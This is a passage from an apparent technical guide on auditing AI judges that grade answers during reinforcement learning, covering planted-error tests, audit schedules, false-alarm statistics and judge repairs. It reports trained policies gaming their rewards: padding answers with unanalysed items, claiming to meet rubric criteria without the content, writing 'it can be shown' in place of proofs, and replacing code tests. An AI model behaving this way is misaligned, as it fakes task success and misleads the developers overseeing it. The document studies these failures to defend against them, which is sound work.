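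A weak judge can do much worse. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 493 pairs of answers. A small language model wrote each pair for one conversation and one criterion, with one answer meant to meet the criterion and the other to violate it. The judge got both answers right in 37.7% of the pairs and both wrong in 17.8%. In about 40%, it gave both the same verdict. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand, but the small model wrote two separate answers instead of making one change to a single answer, so it is harder to tell what the judge missed.

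### Predicting what training will reward

The best example of such a test before training comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each kind of edit changed the reward, on a scale of 100 points:

| Edit to the answer | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 |
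| Meet a criterion only in part | +2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

An answer that loses its key advice and gains one item mentioned without analysis would score about 6 points higher than the original. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so it would favour the altered answer. It is also easier for an untrained model to name things than to work out what the patient should do. Training would therefore probably produce answers that mention more and take less care over the key advice. Coverage rose and appropriateness fell, which roughly matches this prediction.

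Deleting key advice may barely lower the reward even when the judge makes no mistakes, because a reward that adds up points falls little for one omission. The developer should therefore also check the judge's verdict on the criterion that the edit affects. The judge is at fault if it still credits the deleted advice, but the weights are at fault if it withdraws the credit and the reward barely moves. When the same criteria were grouped, naming an item no longer raised the reward (−0.3), but deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 0.8 points.

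The edits predicted harm less well outside medicine. Naming an item raised the reward by 2.4 points in general dialogue and 1.3 in writing, but lowered it by 0.8 in science. If this were the only problem, science should have been the safest field, yet appropriateness fell more there than in dialogue. The researchers point to a second edit, adding correct but unrequested material, which raised the reward by 10.8 points in science and 22.7 in medicine. But it also raised the reward by 18.9 points in writing, where appropriateness improved. Tests like these can show which features a judge rewards, but not always whether rewarding them will make the answers worse. The researchers also designed the edits to resemble what trained policies do, so the medical prediction is less impressive than one made without that knowledge. AI judges supplied both the rewards and the appropriateness scores.

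The same study shows how misleading a test can be without the right control. The researchers had the training judge apply their criterion on fit to the question, which also covers scope, to several versions of the answers:

| Version of the answer | Share the judge rejected |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 54.0% |
| Paraphrased | 56.3% |
| Key sentence deleted | 57.1% |
| Mildly inappropriate recommendation added | 80.5% |
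| Terms from the rubric added | 81.7% |

The judge rejected paraphrases almost as often as answers with the deletion, so its rejections are weak evidence that it detected the deletion. It rejected answers with added rubric terms just as often as those with the inappropriate recommendation, so it may have been reacting to extra material of any kind. When a test adds a harmful sentence, the physician should therefore compare it with a harmless addition of the same length rather than with a paraphrase.

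### Which errors to plant

Mahmoud and colleagues provide a useful checklist of errors. For each of the 53,447 wrong credits in their training runs, GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence on why the judge had failed, and grouping these sentences produced three types. The last column below applies them to the question about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril:

| Type of failure | Share | What the judge does | A possible test |
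|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criteria | 36.0% | Accepts an answer that meets only some parts of a criterion, usually one of two (32.9%) | Delete the kidney warning and keep the one about blood pressure |
| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6% | Infers a claim the answer never makes (17.9%), or overlooks a missing reason or qualification (16.6%) | Delete both warnings and keep "ask a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen" |
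| Loose matching | 29.4% | Accepts material on the same broad topic (21.1%), or a related but different idea (8.3%) | Replace the kidney warning with one about stomach irritation |

With 60 pairs, the developer could build about 20 of each type. But the shares measure how common the failures are, not how harmful they are, so essential criteria and emergency referrals deserve more tests than the table suggests. The reference judgments also came from an AI panel, so the checklist omits any errors the panel shares with the judge, and physicians have to add those.

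All three types involve criteria in the rubric. Adding a harmful sentence that no criterion covers leaves the reward unchanged even if the judge makes no mistakes, so the developer should include a few such sentences to test the rubric. For example, an otherwise good answer could include the false claim that ibuprofen is safe in any quantity if taken with food.

Other tests should check whether the judge rewards style. In their June 2026 study, Wang and colleagues planted a preference for certain words, blessings, self-praise or a particular format. To test for such a preference, the physician adds the feature to an answer and changes nothing else. A judge that fails the test won't necessarily cause trouble, since in two of the eight runs the policy never found the bonus. Policies tended to find a bonus sooner if the feature was already common in their successful answers. In the instruction-following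 task, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in the others, and the policy took 478 steps to exploit it. The favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, and the policy exploited them by step 116. A developer who can't test everything should start with features that are common in the policy's better answers.

Polished writing can also hide substantive errors. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 largest disagreements between proof graders with and without a reference solution. In 80% of these cases, the proof was well presented but had basic logical errors. Their judge also gave almost no credit to some proofs that began with a mistaken approach, abandoned it and then succeeded, whereas human graders marked only the final argument. Some pairs should therefore add a harmless oddity to a good answer to check that the reward does not fall.

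The simplest tests use answers that deserve no credit. In QEDBench, some models ran out of time and returned only the problem statement and an error message. Gonzalez and colleagues report that the human experts gave these responses 0, while GPT-5.2 Pro, the AI judge that matched the experts best overall, repeatedly gave them 0.25 or 0.5 out of 1. It also gave 0.25 to coherent proofs of unrelated statements. With a pass mark of 0.9, these answers still fail. But if the score itself is the reward, a policy that can't solve a problem may get as much reward for writing nothing useful as for making a serious attempt.

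Questions with a false premise also make good tests. One algebra problem in QEDBench asked for a proof of a false statement. The experts gave 0 to answers that claimed to prove it, while nearly all the AI judges gave them 0.9. On another problem, where half of the claim was false, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 3 Pro took marks off answers that correctly pointed this out. A physician could build a similar test from a patient's question about how many days to take antibiotics for a cold. The good answer would explain that antibiotics don't work against colds, and the bad one would give a number of days.

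The developer should keep all these tests out of the training data and withhold some from the people who repair the judge. Otherwise, the judge might later pass only because it has learned to recognize the tests.

### Experts or AI models as builders

Specialists are expensive, and an AI model can write hundreds of faulty answers in an afternoon. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared faulty proofs made by people with faulty proofs made by a model. People took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, chose a target grade from 0 to 7, and added errors that should lower the grade to that target. Two experts graded the resulting 48 proofs. For the second set, Claude Opus 4.6 received one human-made example and did the same task, criticizing and revising each proof until it rated the proof acceptable.

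Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, three of four AI judges (Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B) scored the human-built proofs 1.4 to 2.2 points too high on average. The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored them 0.7 points too low.

The AI-built proofs were slightly easier to grade. The judges scored 0.07 higher on them than on the human-built set, measured by weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. That difference is small for two sets of 48 proofs on six problems, and the judges' results on the two sets were closely correlated (0.89). AI-built tests may therefore be good enough for choosing between judges.

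AI-built proofs are less reliable as individual tests. Two experts checked 50 of them, and the model's intended grade was more than one point away from theirs in 17% of cases. The experts' own grades never differed by more than a point, so the proofs weren't ambiguous. A test with the wrong expected grade can fail a good judge or pass a bad one. Pairs of answers that differ by one error are less vulnerable to this problem, because a specialist only has to confirm which answer is better.

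AI models may also refuse to write the most important tests. Dev and colleagues had GPT-4o edit records of AI agents at work. Human reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records where it was meant to add violations, but only 2 of the 16 where it was meant to remove them. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model's safety training. On three other benchmarks, where the smaller GPT-4o-mini made the edits, the reviewers accepted every edit unchanged. A model asked to insert a lethal dose might refuse or choose a milder error.

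AI models are more clearly useful for finding gaps in a rubric. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model writes an answer that earns full marks despite a serious defect. For example, an answer that placed Paris in Asia earned full marks under a rubric that required only the capital of France. A second model must confirm the defect before a third revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. It repeats this process for up to seven rounds.

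The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers, with one answer in each pair labelled as better. The original rubrics scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time, and the repaired ones 77.1%. This fell to 71.7% when the first model only described possible defects instead of writing a bad answer, so most of the benefit came from having a concrete answer to test. In training, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, with GPT-4.1 judging quality. No specialists took part. A model confirmed the defects, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues warn that its mistakes can end up in the rubric. In medicine, a physician should take over that step, which means reading one short answer and one alleged defect.

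The medical developer could sensibly have physicians choose the errors, an AI model write the paraphrases and other variations, and a second physician check everything. If one physician needs 15 minutes to build a pair and another needs 10 to check it, 60 pairs take 25 hours and cost $3,750 at the rate assumed earlier, the same as having one physician grade 150 answers.

Specialists are needed most for choosing the errors, because a model can only plant errors it can identify. None of these studies covers law, where this limit is easy to see. A model whose training data ended before June 2024 would treat Chevron as good law, so it could not plant the error in the legal example or detect it as a judge.

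## Auditing across a training run and acting on the results

Planted errors show which mistakes the judge might reward. To learn which ones the policy has started to exploit, the medical developer has to repeat the audit as training goes on. For a run of 500 steps, the schedule could be:

- **Before training:** Physicians grade answers from the untrained policy. This baseline gives the judge's error rate before the policy has adapted to it.
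- **At steps 100, 200, 300 and 400:** They grade a new sample from the latest checkpoint.
- **After a warning sign:** They grade an extra sample as soon as possible.
- **Before release:** They grade the exact version that users will get, on prompts from outside the training set.

The best time for a single audit is unclear from published runs. In the experiments with planted flaws, policies began exploiting the flaws between steps 68 and 478. Step size also varies between runs, so a developer using a higher learning rate should audit more often.

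Every audit has to use the same grading procedure. If two physicians and a tie-breaker graded the baseline and a single physician graded the answers from step 200, the judge's error rate would seem to rise because one physician makes more mistakes than a panel. The developer can still save money mid-run by using one physician per answer, as long as it compares the results with the first physician's marks from the baseline. Mixing a few baseline answers into each later batch shows whether the physicians have become stricter.

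### Five audits, five chances of a false alarm

Under the developer's 20% rule, a judge with a steady 11% error rate passes an audit of 150 answers about 80% of the time, but passes five in a row only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The developer should therefore save this strict rule for the audit before release, and pause earlier only if the error rate has clearly risen above the baseline.

Even that rule produces false alarms. A test at the 5% level gives one in 5% of audits when nothing has changed. Over five independent audits, the chance of at least one is

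1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of audits. Testing each of five audits at the 1% level lowers the overall chance of a false alarm to 4.9%, but makes real problems harder to detect. If the judge's error rate rises from its normal 8% to 15%, an audit of 150 answers has about a 74% chance of detecting the change at the 1% level, compared with about 87% at the 5% level.

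Confirming each alarm is often better. The developer keeps the 5% level and pays physicians to grade another 150 answers from the same checkpoint only after an alarm. It acts only if the second batch also fails. Five audits then have a 1.2% chance of a confirmed false alarm, and each detects the rise to 15% about 77% of the time. Audits prompted by warning signs also need confirmation because they too can raise false alarms.

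These calculations treat the 8% as known. If it comes from a small baseline sample, an unlucky sample will distort every later comparison, so it makes sense to collect extra gradings for the baseline. The rule on emergency referrals doesn't need this kind of correction, because rereading the answer settles each case.

### Cheap signals between audits

A lot can go wrong in 100 steps, so the developer also needs signals that it can check without physicians. In their work on rubric dropout, Yang and colleagues tracked four measures, three of them on test prompts that both AI judges graded every 20 steps. The last column gives the averages for steps 400 to 600 of their main medical run:

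| Measure | What it tracks | Late average |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge's score | The best available estimate of quality | 28.2% |
| Gap between the judges | How far the training judge overrates the policy | 40.3 points |
| Overclaimed criteria | The share that the training judge accepts and the stronger one rejects | 40.4% |
| Reward on training prompts | What training optimizes | 98.0% |

The 98% training reward does not reflect the problems in the other three rows. The warning sign is a stronger judge's score that falls while the training judge's score keeps rising. A large gap between the two scores may only mean that one judge is stricter.

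Length is even easier to track. Late in Yang and colleagues' science run, every answer from the ordinary policy reached the length limit. A sudden change in length is a good reason to have someone read the answers, though longer answers aren't necessarily worse.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. A policy that has learned what the rubrics ask for should write much the same answer whether or not it can see the rubric. For each of 300 test prompts, they show the current policy the rubric and have it write ten answers. They then calculate how likely the same policy would have been to write those answers without the rubric:

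gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubrics' criteria. If the gap shrank from −0.30 to −0.12 by step 200 and then widened to −0.15, the policy would probably have stopped learning to meet them, even if its reward was still rising.

In Mahmoud and colleagues' four main runs, the gap's correlation with the AI reference panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that rise early and then flatten will often correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. With the weak judges, the training reward peaked at or next to the final checkpoint, so it gave no reason to stop training.

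However, an error of 100 steps is a whole interval in the developer's schedule. The gap also can't reveal a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end, although graders without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

The developer could call an extra audit if the stronger judge's score stays below its peak for three checks in a row while the reward rises, if the median answer doubles in length, or if the self-internalization gap widens twice in a row. It should write these triggers down before training. It should run every scheduled audit even if no trigger is met, because the stronger judge and the training judge may be making the same mistakes.

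### Why stronger AI judges miss the same errors

AI models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and a fluent argument with a missing step can mislead all of them. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, tested for this weakness by comparing models' verdicts on 888 AI-written proofs in university mathematics with those of experts with doctoral-level training. Every model tested was better at accepting valid proofs than at rejecting invalid ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort accepted 27% of the invalid proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro 51% and Claude Opus 4.8 62%.

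If those three models erred independently, all of them would accept about 8% of the invalid proofs. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, the figure would be 27%. The correlations between AI judges in other studies suggest that the truth is well above 8%. (Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which another AI model had been uncertain, so all these rates are probably higher than on ordinary proofs.)

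The models' explanations were less reliable than their verdicts. When Kong and colleagues also required a model to find the errors the experts had found, the share of invalid proofs it handled correctly fell by 12 percentage points on average. A stronger AI judge may therefore correctly reject a bad answer for the wrong reasons, which makes it a poor guide to what needs fixing.

### MiniMax's perfect-score proofs

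*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run at the AI company MiniMax in which a single AI judge graded proofs of competition problems against a rubric. The training metrics looked healthy for several hundred steps, but over that time the proofs grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and roughly 80% came to follow one template, with numbered steps, a verification section and a final answer. The policy often wrote a phrase such as "it can be shown" in place of the hard part of an argument.

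An "expert judge" later re-graded 30 proofs from steps 200 to 250, nearly all of which the training judge had rated perfect. The expert judge rated 5 (17%) correct, 15 partly correct and 10 incorrect. Their average score was 0.55, compared with 0.99 from the training judge.

An AI model, rather than mathematicians, appears to have done this grading, although Chen and colleagues never say so outright. They write that the expert judge was "prompted" with the problem, the reference solution and the rubric, and they summarize its "structured response".

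The expert judge also made elementary mistakes when grading two of the four proofs that the paper prints. One is about moving coins between six boxes, from the 2010 International Mathematical Olympiad. The policy gave the official answer, that the target position is reachable. The expert judge called it unreachable, claiming that a weighted sum of the coins never changes, but moving a coin out of the first box changes that sum from 63 to 66. For the other proof, the expert judge offered 9 = (5² − 1)/(2² − 1) as a counterexample, but the right-hand side is 8. Both proofs may still have deserved low marks because they had real gaps.

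The 17% figure is therefore good evidence that the training judge was far too lenient, but it doesn't establish well how lenient it was. Even if every grade were right, the 95% interval would run from 7% to 34%. A few hours of mathematicians' time would have made the finding much stronger.

For its next model, M3, MiniMax rebuilt the judge in four layers:

1. Simple rules give a score of zero to empty, repetitive or overlong answers.
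2. A separate model strips out stock openings, step headings and verification sections.
3. Three AI judges score what remains, two with the rubric and one that looks for errors without it.
4. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

Chen and colleagues chose the lowest score because they consider false positives more harmful than false negatives. They accept that this rejects more correct proofs but don't measure how many. They noticed that, as a side effect, M3 tends to write long, exhaustive case analyses, the safest way to satisfy the strictest of three judges. An expert review confirmed that all nine of its full-mark solutions to two recent olympiads were correct. However, those solutions came from a search through many attempts, and Chen and colleagues don't report repeating the 30-proof test on the new training run.

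### DeepSeek's experts and their automated replacement

The AI company DeepSeek used human experts from the start in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Mathematicians scored a random sample of AI-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and DeepSeek trained a judge to give the same scores. The judge could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it had invented the errors it cited, so experts also graded its written analyses. A second model learned from those grades to check whether the alleged errors were real.

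With this second model's feedback in the judge's training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The second model also measured that quality, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The medical developer can copy the idea by having physicians check the judge's reasons after they have locked their own marks, because a judge that rejects an answer for an imaginary error will probably get the next one wrong.

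As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find, and experts took longer to label new proofs. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts AI-written analyses to review, then automated the labelling itself. The judge analysed each proof several times, and other runs of the judge checked the errors it reported. A proof received the lowest score that enough of these checks supported, or full marks if no run found a real error. The team sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them from the dataset.

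In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues justify the change in one sentence, saying that quality checks found good agreement with experts. They give no sample size or agreement rate and don't explain how the experts checked the labels.

The procedure's weak point is that if every run misses an error, the proof receives full marks and the judge is then trained to treat such proofs as correct. This is most likely in the last rounds, when the errors are subtlest. Experts could read a random sample of the proofs labelled correct in each round as a modest safeguard. As with the emergency referrals, finding no errors in 60 proofs would put the error rate below about 5%.

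Experts graded the finished system's best proofs, which solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system had refined and checked those proofs many times, so this result doesn't show how accurate the training labels were.

### Matching the repair to the fault

Once an audit has found a problem, the physicians' written reasons should determine the repair:

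| What the physicians find | Repair | Risk of new false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes of many kinds, in both directions | Use a better judge model | Low |
| Too much leniency on one kind of criterion | Make the judge's instructions stricter | High on other kinds of task |
| Credit for things the answer only claims to do | Require a supporting quotation | Moderate |
| Errors that the judge catches on some attempts and misses on others | Take the lowest of several verdicts | High |
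| Correct verdicts that reward bad answers | Rewrite or regroup the criteria | Depends on the new wording |
| Worse answers than at an earlier checkpoint | Roll back, then repair the judge or rubric | None |
| Repairs that keep failing new tests | Stop training | None |

**A better judge** is the only one of these repairs with evidence that it can reduce both false positives and false negatives. Measured against the AI panel on the untrained policy's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini gave false positives on 10.3% of criteria and false negatives on 6.8%. Mahmoud and colleagues found rates of 4.8% and 3.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. The much smaller GPT-OSS-20B came close, with 5.0% and 4.5%, so a better judge isn't always much more expensive. A larger judge isn't always more accurate, since Qwen3-30B-A3B gave false positives on 37.1% of criteria.

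Stricter instructions are easy to try, but they can make an AI judge reject many correct answers. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) compares several prompts for the same judge. On a set of proofs, switching from a general prompt to a stricter one raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 18% to 58%. The share of correct proofs that the judge accepted fell from 99.9% to 87%, which is a reasonable trade-off. But on problems with a final answer, the same change cut the share of correct solutions accepted from 75% to 16%. A medical developer that tightens its judge's prompt because of missing emergency referrals should therefore also test the new prompt on other questions, such as those about diet.

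**A required quotation** addresses answers that praise themselves. In *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), one policy learned to write that its response met the rubric criteria, without supplying the required content. Software flagged such language in 75.2% of its answers. When the AI judge re-graded the flagged answers under instructions to ignore such claims, the policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The score of a policy with a different starting point fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. Only 1.7% of that policy's answers were flagged and re-graded, however, so the small drop is little evidence that the new instructions spare good answers.

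For their final results, Wang and colleagues also made another AI judge quote the text that supported each credit, then checked that the quotation was in the answer. For the ibuprofen criterion, the judge would have to quote a warning about the kidneys, which the half-warning doesn't contain. A quotation can still be irrelevant or medically wrong, and there is nothing to quote for criteria about the whole answer, such as whether it is concise.

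**Taking the lowest of several verdicts** rejects more bad answers, but also more good ones. Suppose each of three judges independently accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones. If an answer passes only when all three accept it, 0.8% of bad answers pass and 27% of good ones are rejected. Real judges share errors, so the developer should expect a smaller reduction in accepted bad answers.

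Kong and colleagues use an even stricter rule for their own AI judge, which grades each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. They also saw another source of false negatives in their training data. Because they had selected difficult cases, their roughly 2,000 expert-labelled examples were mostly bad proofs, and a judge trained on those alone would tend to reject too many good ones. They therefore added about 1,200 proofs that AI models had repaired using the experts' corrections. A medical developer who repairs a judge with physicians' labels should likewise include plenty of cases where physicians confirmed that the judge was right to give credit.

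The study of rubric rewards in medicine found that regrouping criteria helped when a group earned points only if all its criteria were met. Yang and colleagues tried a milder change, ignoring a random half of the criteria at each training step so that the policy couldn't rely on any one of them. Over the later part of training, this raised the stronger AI judge's score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

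Near-duplicate criteria weaken this method. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the chance that all three are dropped together is 12.5%. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped whole groups, which added between 0.8 and 2.8 points in six comparisons. The largest gain is doubtful because grouping did 1.1 points worse in an earlier pair of runs in the same setting. A medical developer should also exempt criteria about emergency referrals from random dropping.

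**Rolling back** to an earlier checkpoint can recover lost quality, such as the HealthBench points lost after step 200 in the weak-judge run. It isn't enough on its own, because the policy would learn the same habits again if training resumed with the same judge. It also isn't always necessary, since policies have unlearned widespread cheating when a reliable check corrected their rewards.

### Audits that correct the reward

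In ordinary audits, the developer finds errors after the policy has learned from them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, instead check some of the answers in each training step and correct their rewards before the update. Their policies wrote computer code and were rewarded for passing a weak check, such as a test that the policy could replace with its own. A strong check could detect whether the policy had passed by cheating.

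They check first the prompts on which the fewest answers passed. GRPO rewards an answer for beating the others to the same prompt, so a lone cheat gains the most. With 16 answers per prompt, of which k pass, each passing answer has an advantage of

√(15 × (16 − k) / (16k))

That is 3.75 if only one passes and 0.56 if 12 do. A check on the lone cheat therefore prevents much more harm.

A cheat that the auditors catch receives a lower reward than an ordinary failure. If a pass receives a and a failure receives b, a caught cheat receives 2b − a, which is −1 when a pass receives 1 and a failure 0. If caught cheats received 0, every response in a group of four cheats and 12 failures would have the same reward, and the group would provide no training signal for GRPO. With −1, the update pushes the policy away from cheating exactly as hard as it would have pushed towards cheating if the cheats had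 passed.

Li and colleagues tested this on programming problems, starting from a policy that cheated in about a quarter of its answers. Each method could check about a third of the passing answers, and they ran each of the three kinds of audit three times:

| Which answers they checked | Cheating in the last 10 of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| Prompts with the fewest passes first | Near 0 |
| Prompts in random order | 36–52% |
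| Single answers at random | 46–56% |
| None | 53% |

The targeted audits also needed about half as many checks as the random ones, because fewer answers passed once the cheating stopped. When caught cheats received only the ordinary failing reward, checking the prompts with the fewest passes worked no better than checking random ones. When audits could check only 10% of passing answers, cheating stayed above 40%.

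Applying this to a specialist panel would be difficult. The strong check was a cheap program assumed to be reliable, and Li and colleagues did not test an expensive or imperfect one. One of their 40-step runs had a budget of 1,498 checks. If each check took ten minutes, physicians would need about 250 hours and cost about $37,000, and training would have to wait for them at every step. When a physician wrongly rejected a good answer, the policy would receive a larger penalty than for an ordinary failure. If the physicians shared a blind spot, the policy would learn to exploit that instead. Rubric rewards also vary continuously, so "pass" and "fail" would need new definitions.

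These checks couldn't serve as an audit either. Prompts on which many answers pass may have no chance of being selected, so the results don't give an overall error rate.

### Keeping repair labels out of the test

After a failed audit, the developer can use the physicians' 150 graded answers to improve the judge, but can't then use the same answers to test whether the repair worked. Suppose the developer tries 20 new prompts for the judge, each with a true error rate of 15%. If the prompts' errors on the sample are unrelated, the best of the 20 will appear to have an error rate of about 9.6% through luck alone. A judge trained directly on the physicians' grades could appear even more accurate by memorizing them.

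The developer should therefore split the sample before anyone reads the results, for example into 75 answers for repair and 75 for testing. It should split by prompt, as Chen and colleagues did when they trained a model to imitate their four-layer judge. If one answer to a prompt were used for repair and another for testing, the repaired judge could pass the test by reproducing the physicians' opinion of the first. The developer should keep near-identical prompts in the same set for the same reason.

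Someone outside the repair team should hold the test labels and run the repaired judge on those answers once. The physicians have already marked every criterion in them, so they only need to regrade criteria whose wording the repair changed. The test should include good answers as well as bad ones and report false negatives separately, or an overly strict repair will look like a success. If the judge fails and the team studies its mistakes, those 75 answers become repair labels too, and the next test needs new answers.

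Even an untouched test set may miss flaws that only the new judge has, because its answers come from a policy that learned to exploit the old judge. Before resuming training, the developer can look for such flaws by repeating the best-of-16 rehearsal with the new judge. The next audit should come early, perhaps 50 steps after training resumes rather than 100.

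## What an audit result can and cannot justify

Suppose a repaired judge passes its next audit, on answers from step 400. The medical developer could then make several claims, listed here from the easiest to support to the hardest:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The judge ranks models acceptably on a benchmark | Experts grade answers from several models and rank the models in much the same order |
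| The developer can correct the judge's average score | Experts grade a random sample of the answers that the score describes |
| The judge was good enough as a reward up to this checkpoint | Experts grade the policy's latest answers, including top-scoring ones, and the error rate stays within a preset limit. They also prefer these answers to the untrained policy's |
| The judge is good enough for further training | Several audits show no rise in errors, the judge passes tests with planted errors, and the developer keeps auditing |
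| The trained model is safe to use | Studies with real users show what happens after they read the answers |

A judge can rank models well even if many of its verdicts are wrong, because errors that affect all the models alike cancel out. On LEXRUBRIC, the benchmark of Chinese legal questions, the judge agreed only moderately with experts on single criteria (kappa 0.59), but its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.80 with theirs. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and AI models grade written legal answers, lists these figures and notes that a judge that gave every answer three points too many would still correlate perfectly with the examiners. It would rank the candidates correctly but pass some who should have failed.

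With GRPO, a judge that is equally generous to every response to a prompt would do no harm, because the update subtracts the average reward for that prompt. An accurate average score is little evidence of a good reward, because a developer can correct the average of even a bad judge while the policy still learns from the uncorrected verdicts.

### Why one checkpoint does not cover the next

Physicians who grade answers from step 400 see the habits the policy has learned by then. If they find few errors among the top-scoring answers, the judge has probably not done much damage by that step. The result doesn't justify the same conclusion about later steps, because further training changes the policy and nobody has graded the answers it will write.

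In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200. Physicians might have been right to prefer that checkpoint to the untrained policy, but their preference would have been a bad reason to train for another 250 steps. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a judge from the same model family as the training judge. Before training, the judge from that family passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria. After training, it did so on nearly half. Both graders were AI models, so the figures show growing disagreement between them, not errors confirmed by physicians.

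A claim about further training is a forecast. Repeated audits and tests with planted errors make it more credible, but they justify continuing training only until the next audit.

### Correcting a pass rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It needs two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The corrected estimate is

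true quality = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 80% of the policy's answers before training, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The formula puts the share of correct answers at (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.60 / 0.75 = 80%. The raw pass rate happens to be right because the errors cancel. Of 100 answers, the judge rejects 4 of the 80 correct ones and accepts 4 of the 20 wrong ones.

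After training, the judge passes 90% of answers. With the old sensitivity and specificity, the formula gives 0.70 / 0.75 = 93%, which looks like a large improvement. The developer then has physicians grade a fresh sample and finds that sensitivity is still 0.95 but specificity has dropped to 0.30. With these values, true quality is 0.20 / 0.25 = 80%, so the answers have not improved. The pass rate rose because the judge now accepts 14 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 4.

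With the old calibration, the corrected estimate was less accurate than the raw pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that the judge treats both correct and wrong answers the same way in the calibration set as in the test set. That is often reasonable on a benchmark, where models may differ mainly in how many answers they get right. In their simulations, the correction stayed unbiased when the share of correct answers differed between the two sets, while the other corrections they tried became biased. They warn, however, that a judge may react to length or style. Training can change both, and it favors changes that raise the judge's scores.

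Fresh labels solve this problem but make the formula less useful. Suppose the physicians grade 150 randomly drawn answers and the judge grades so many that its pass rate is almost exact. After training, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 17 points, because the formula divides by only 0.25. Counting the answers that the physicians pass gives a margin of about 6 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction is more precise than counting only if both are above roughly 85%, or above 89% if the policy is right 80% of the time. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users compare chatbots' answers, was accurate enough.

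### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is better suited to a fresh sample. Like the method in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, it corrects the judge's average on all outputs using the answers that experts have graded:

estimate = judge's average on all outputs + average of (expert's grade − judge's grade) on the sample

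In the example, the judge passes 90% of all answers. In the sample, the judge passes 90% and physicians pass 80%, so the estimated share of all answers that physicians would pass is 90% − 10% = 80%. This estimate is valid whatever errors the judge makes, as long as the developer drew the sample at random.

A later version of the method gives the judge's scores less weight when they predict the experts' grades poorly. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, builds this version into evalstats, a free software package released with the paper in September. Arawjo suggests checking the squared correlation between the judge's and the experts' grades. Above about 0.4, the judge's scores are worth as much as increasing the number of human labels by half. Below 0.2, they are hardly worth using. In the example, training takes the judge from one side of this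 range to the other:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 80% | 90% |
| True quality | 80% | 80% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 5% | 16% |
| Squared correlation with physicians' grades | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Value of 150 physician gradings, if the judge grades 10,000 answers | 336 gradings | 168 gradings |

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition under comparison, and evalstats reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15. For the medical developer, each checkpoint is a condition, so comparing two takes at least 60 labels. The method works properly with 30 labels per condition, but the result can still be imprecise. If the true pass rate is 80%, an estimate from 30 labels alone has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

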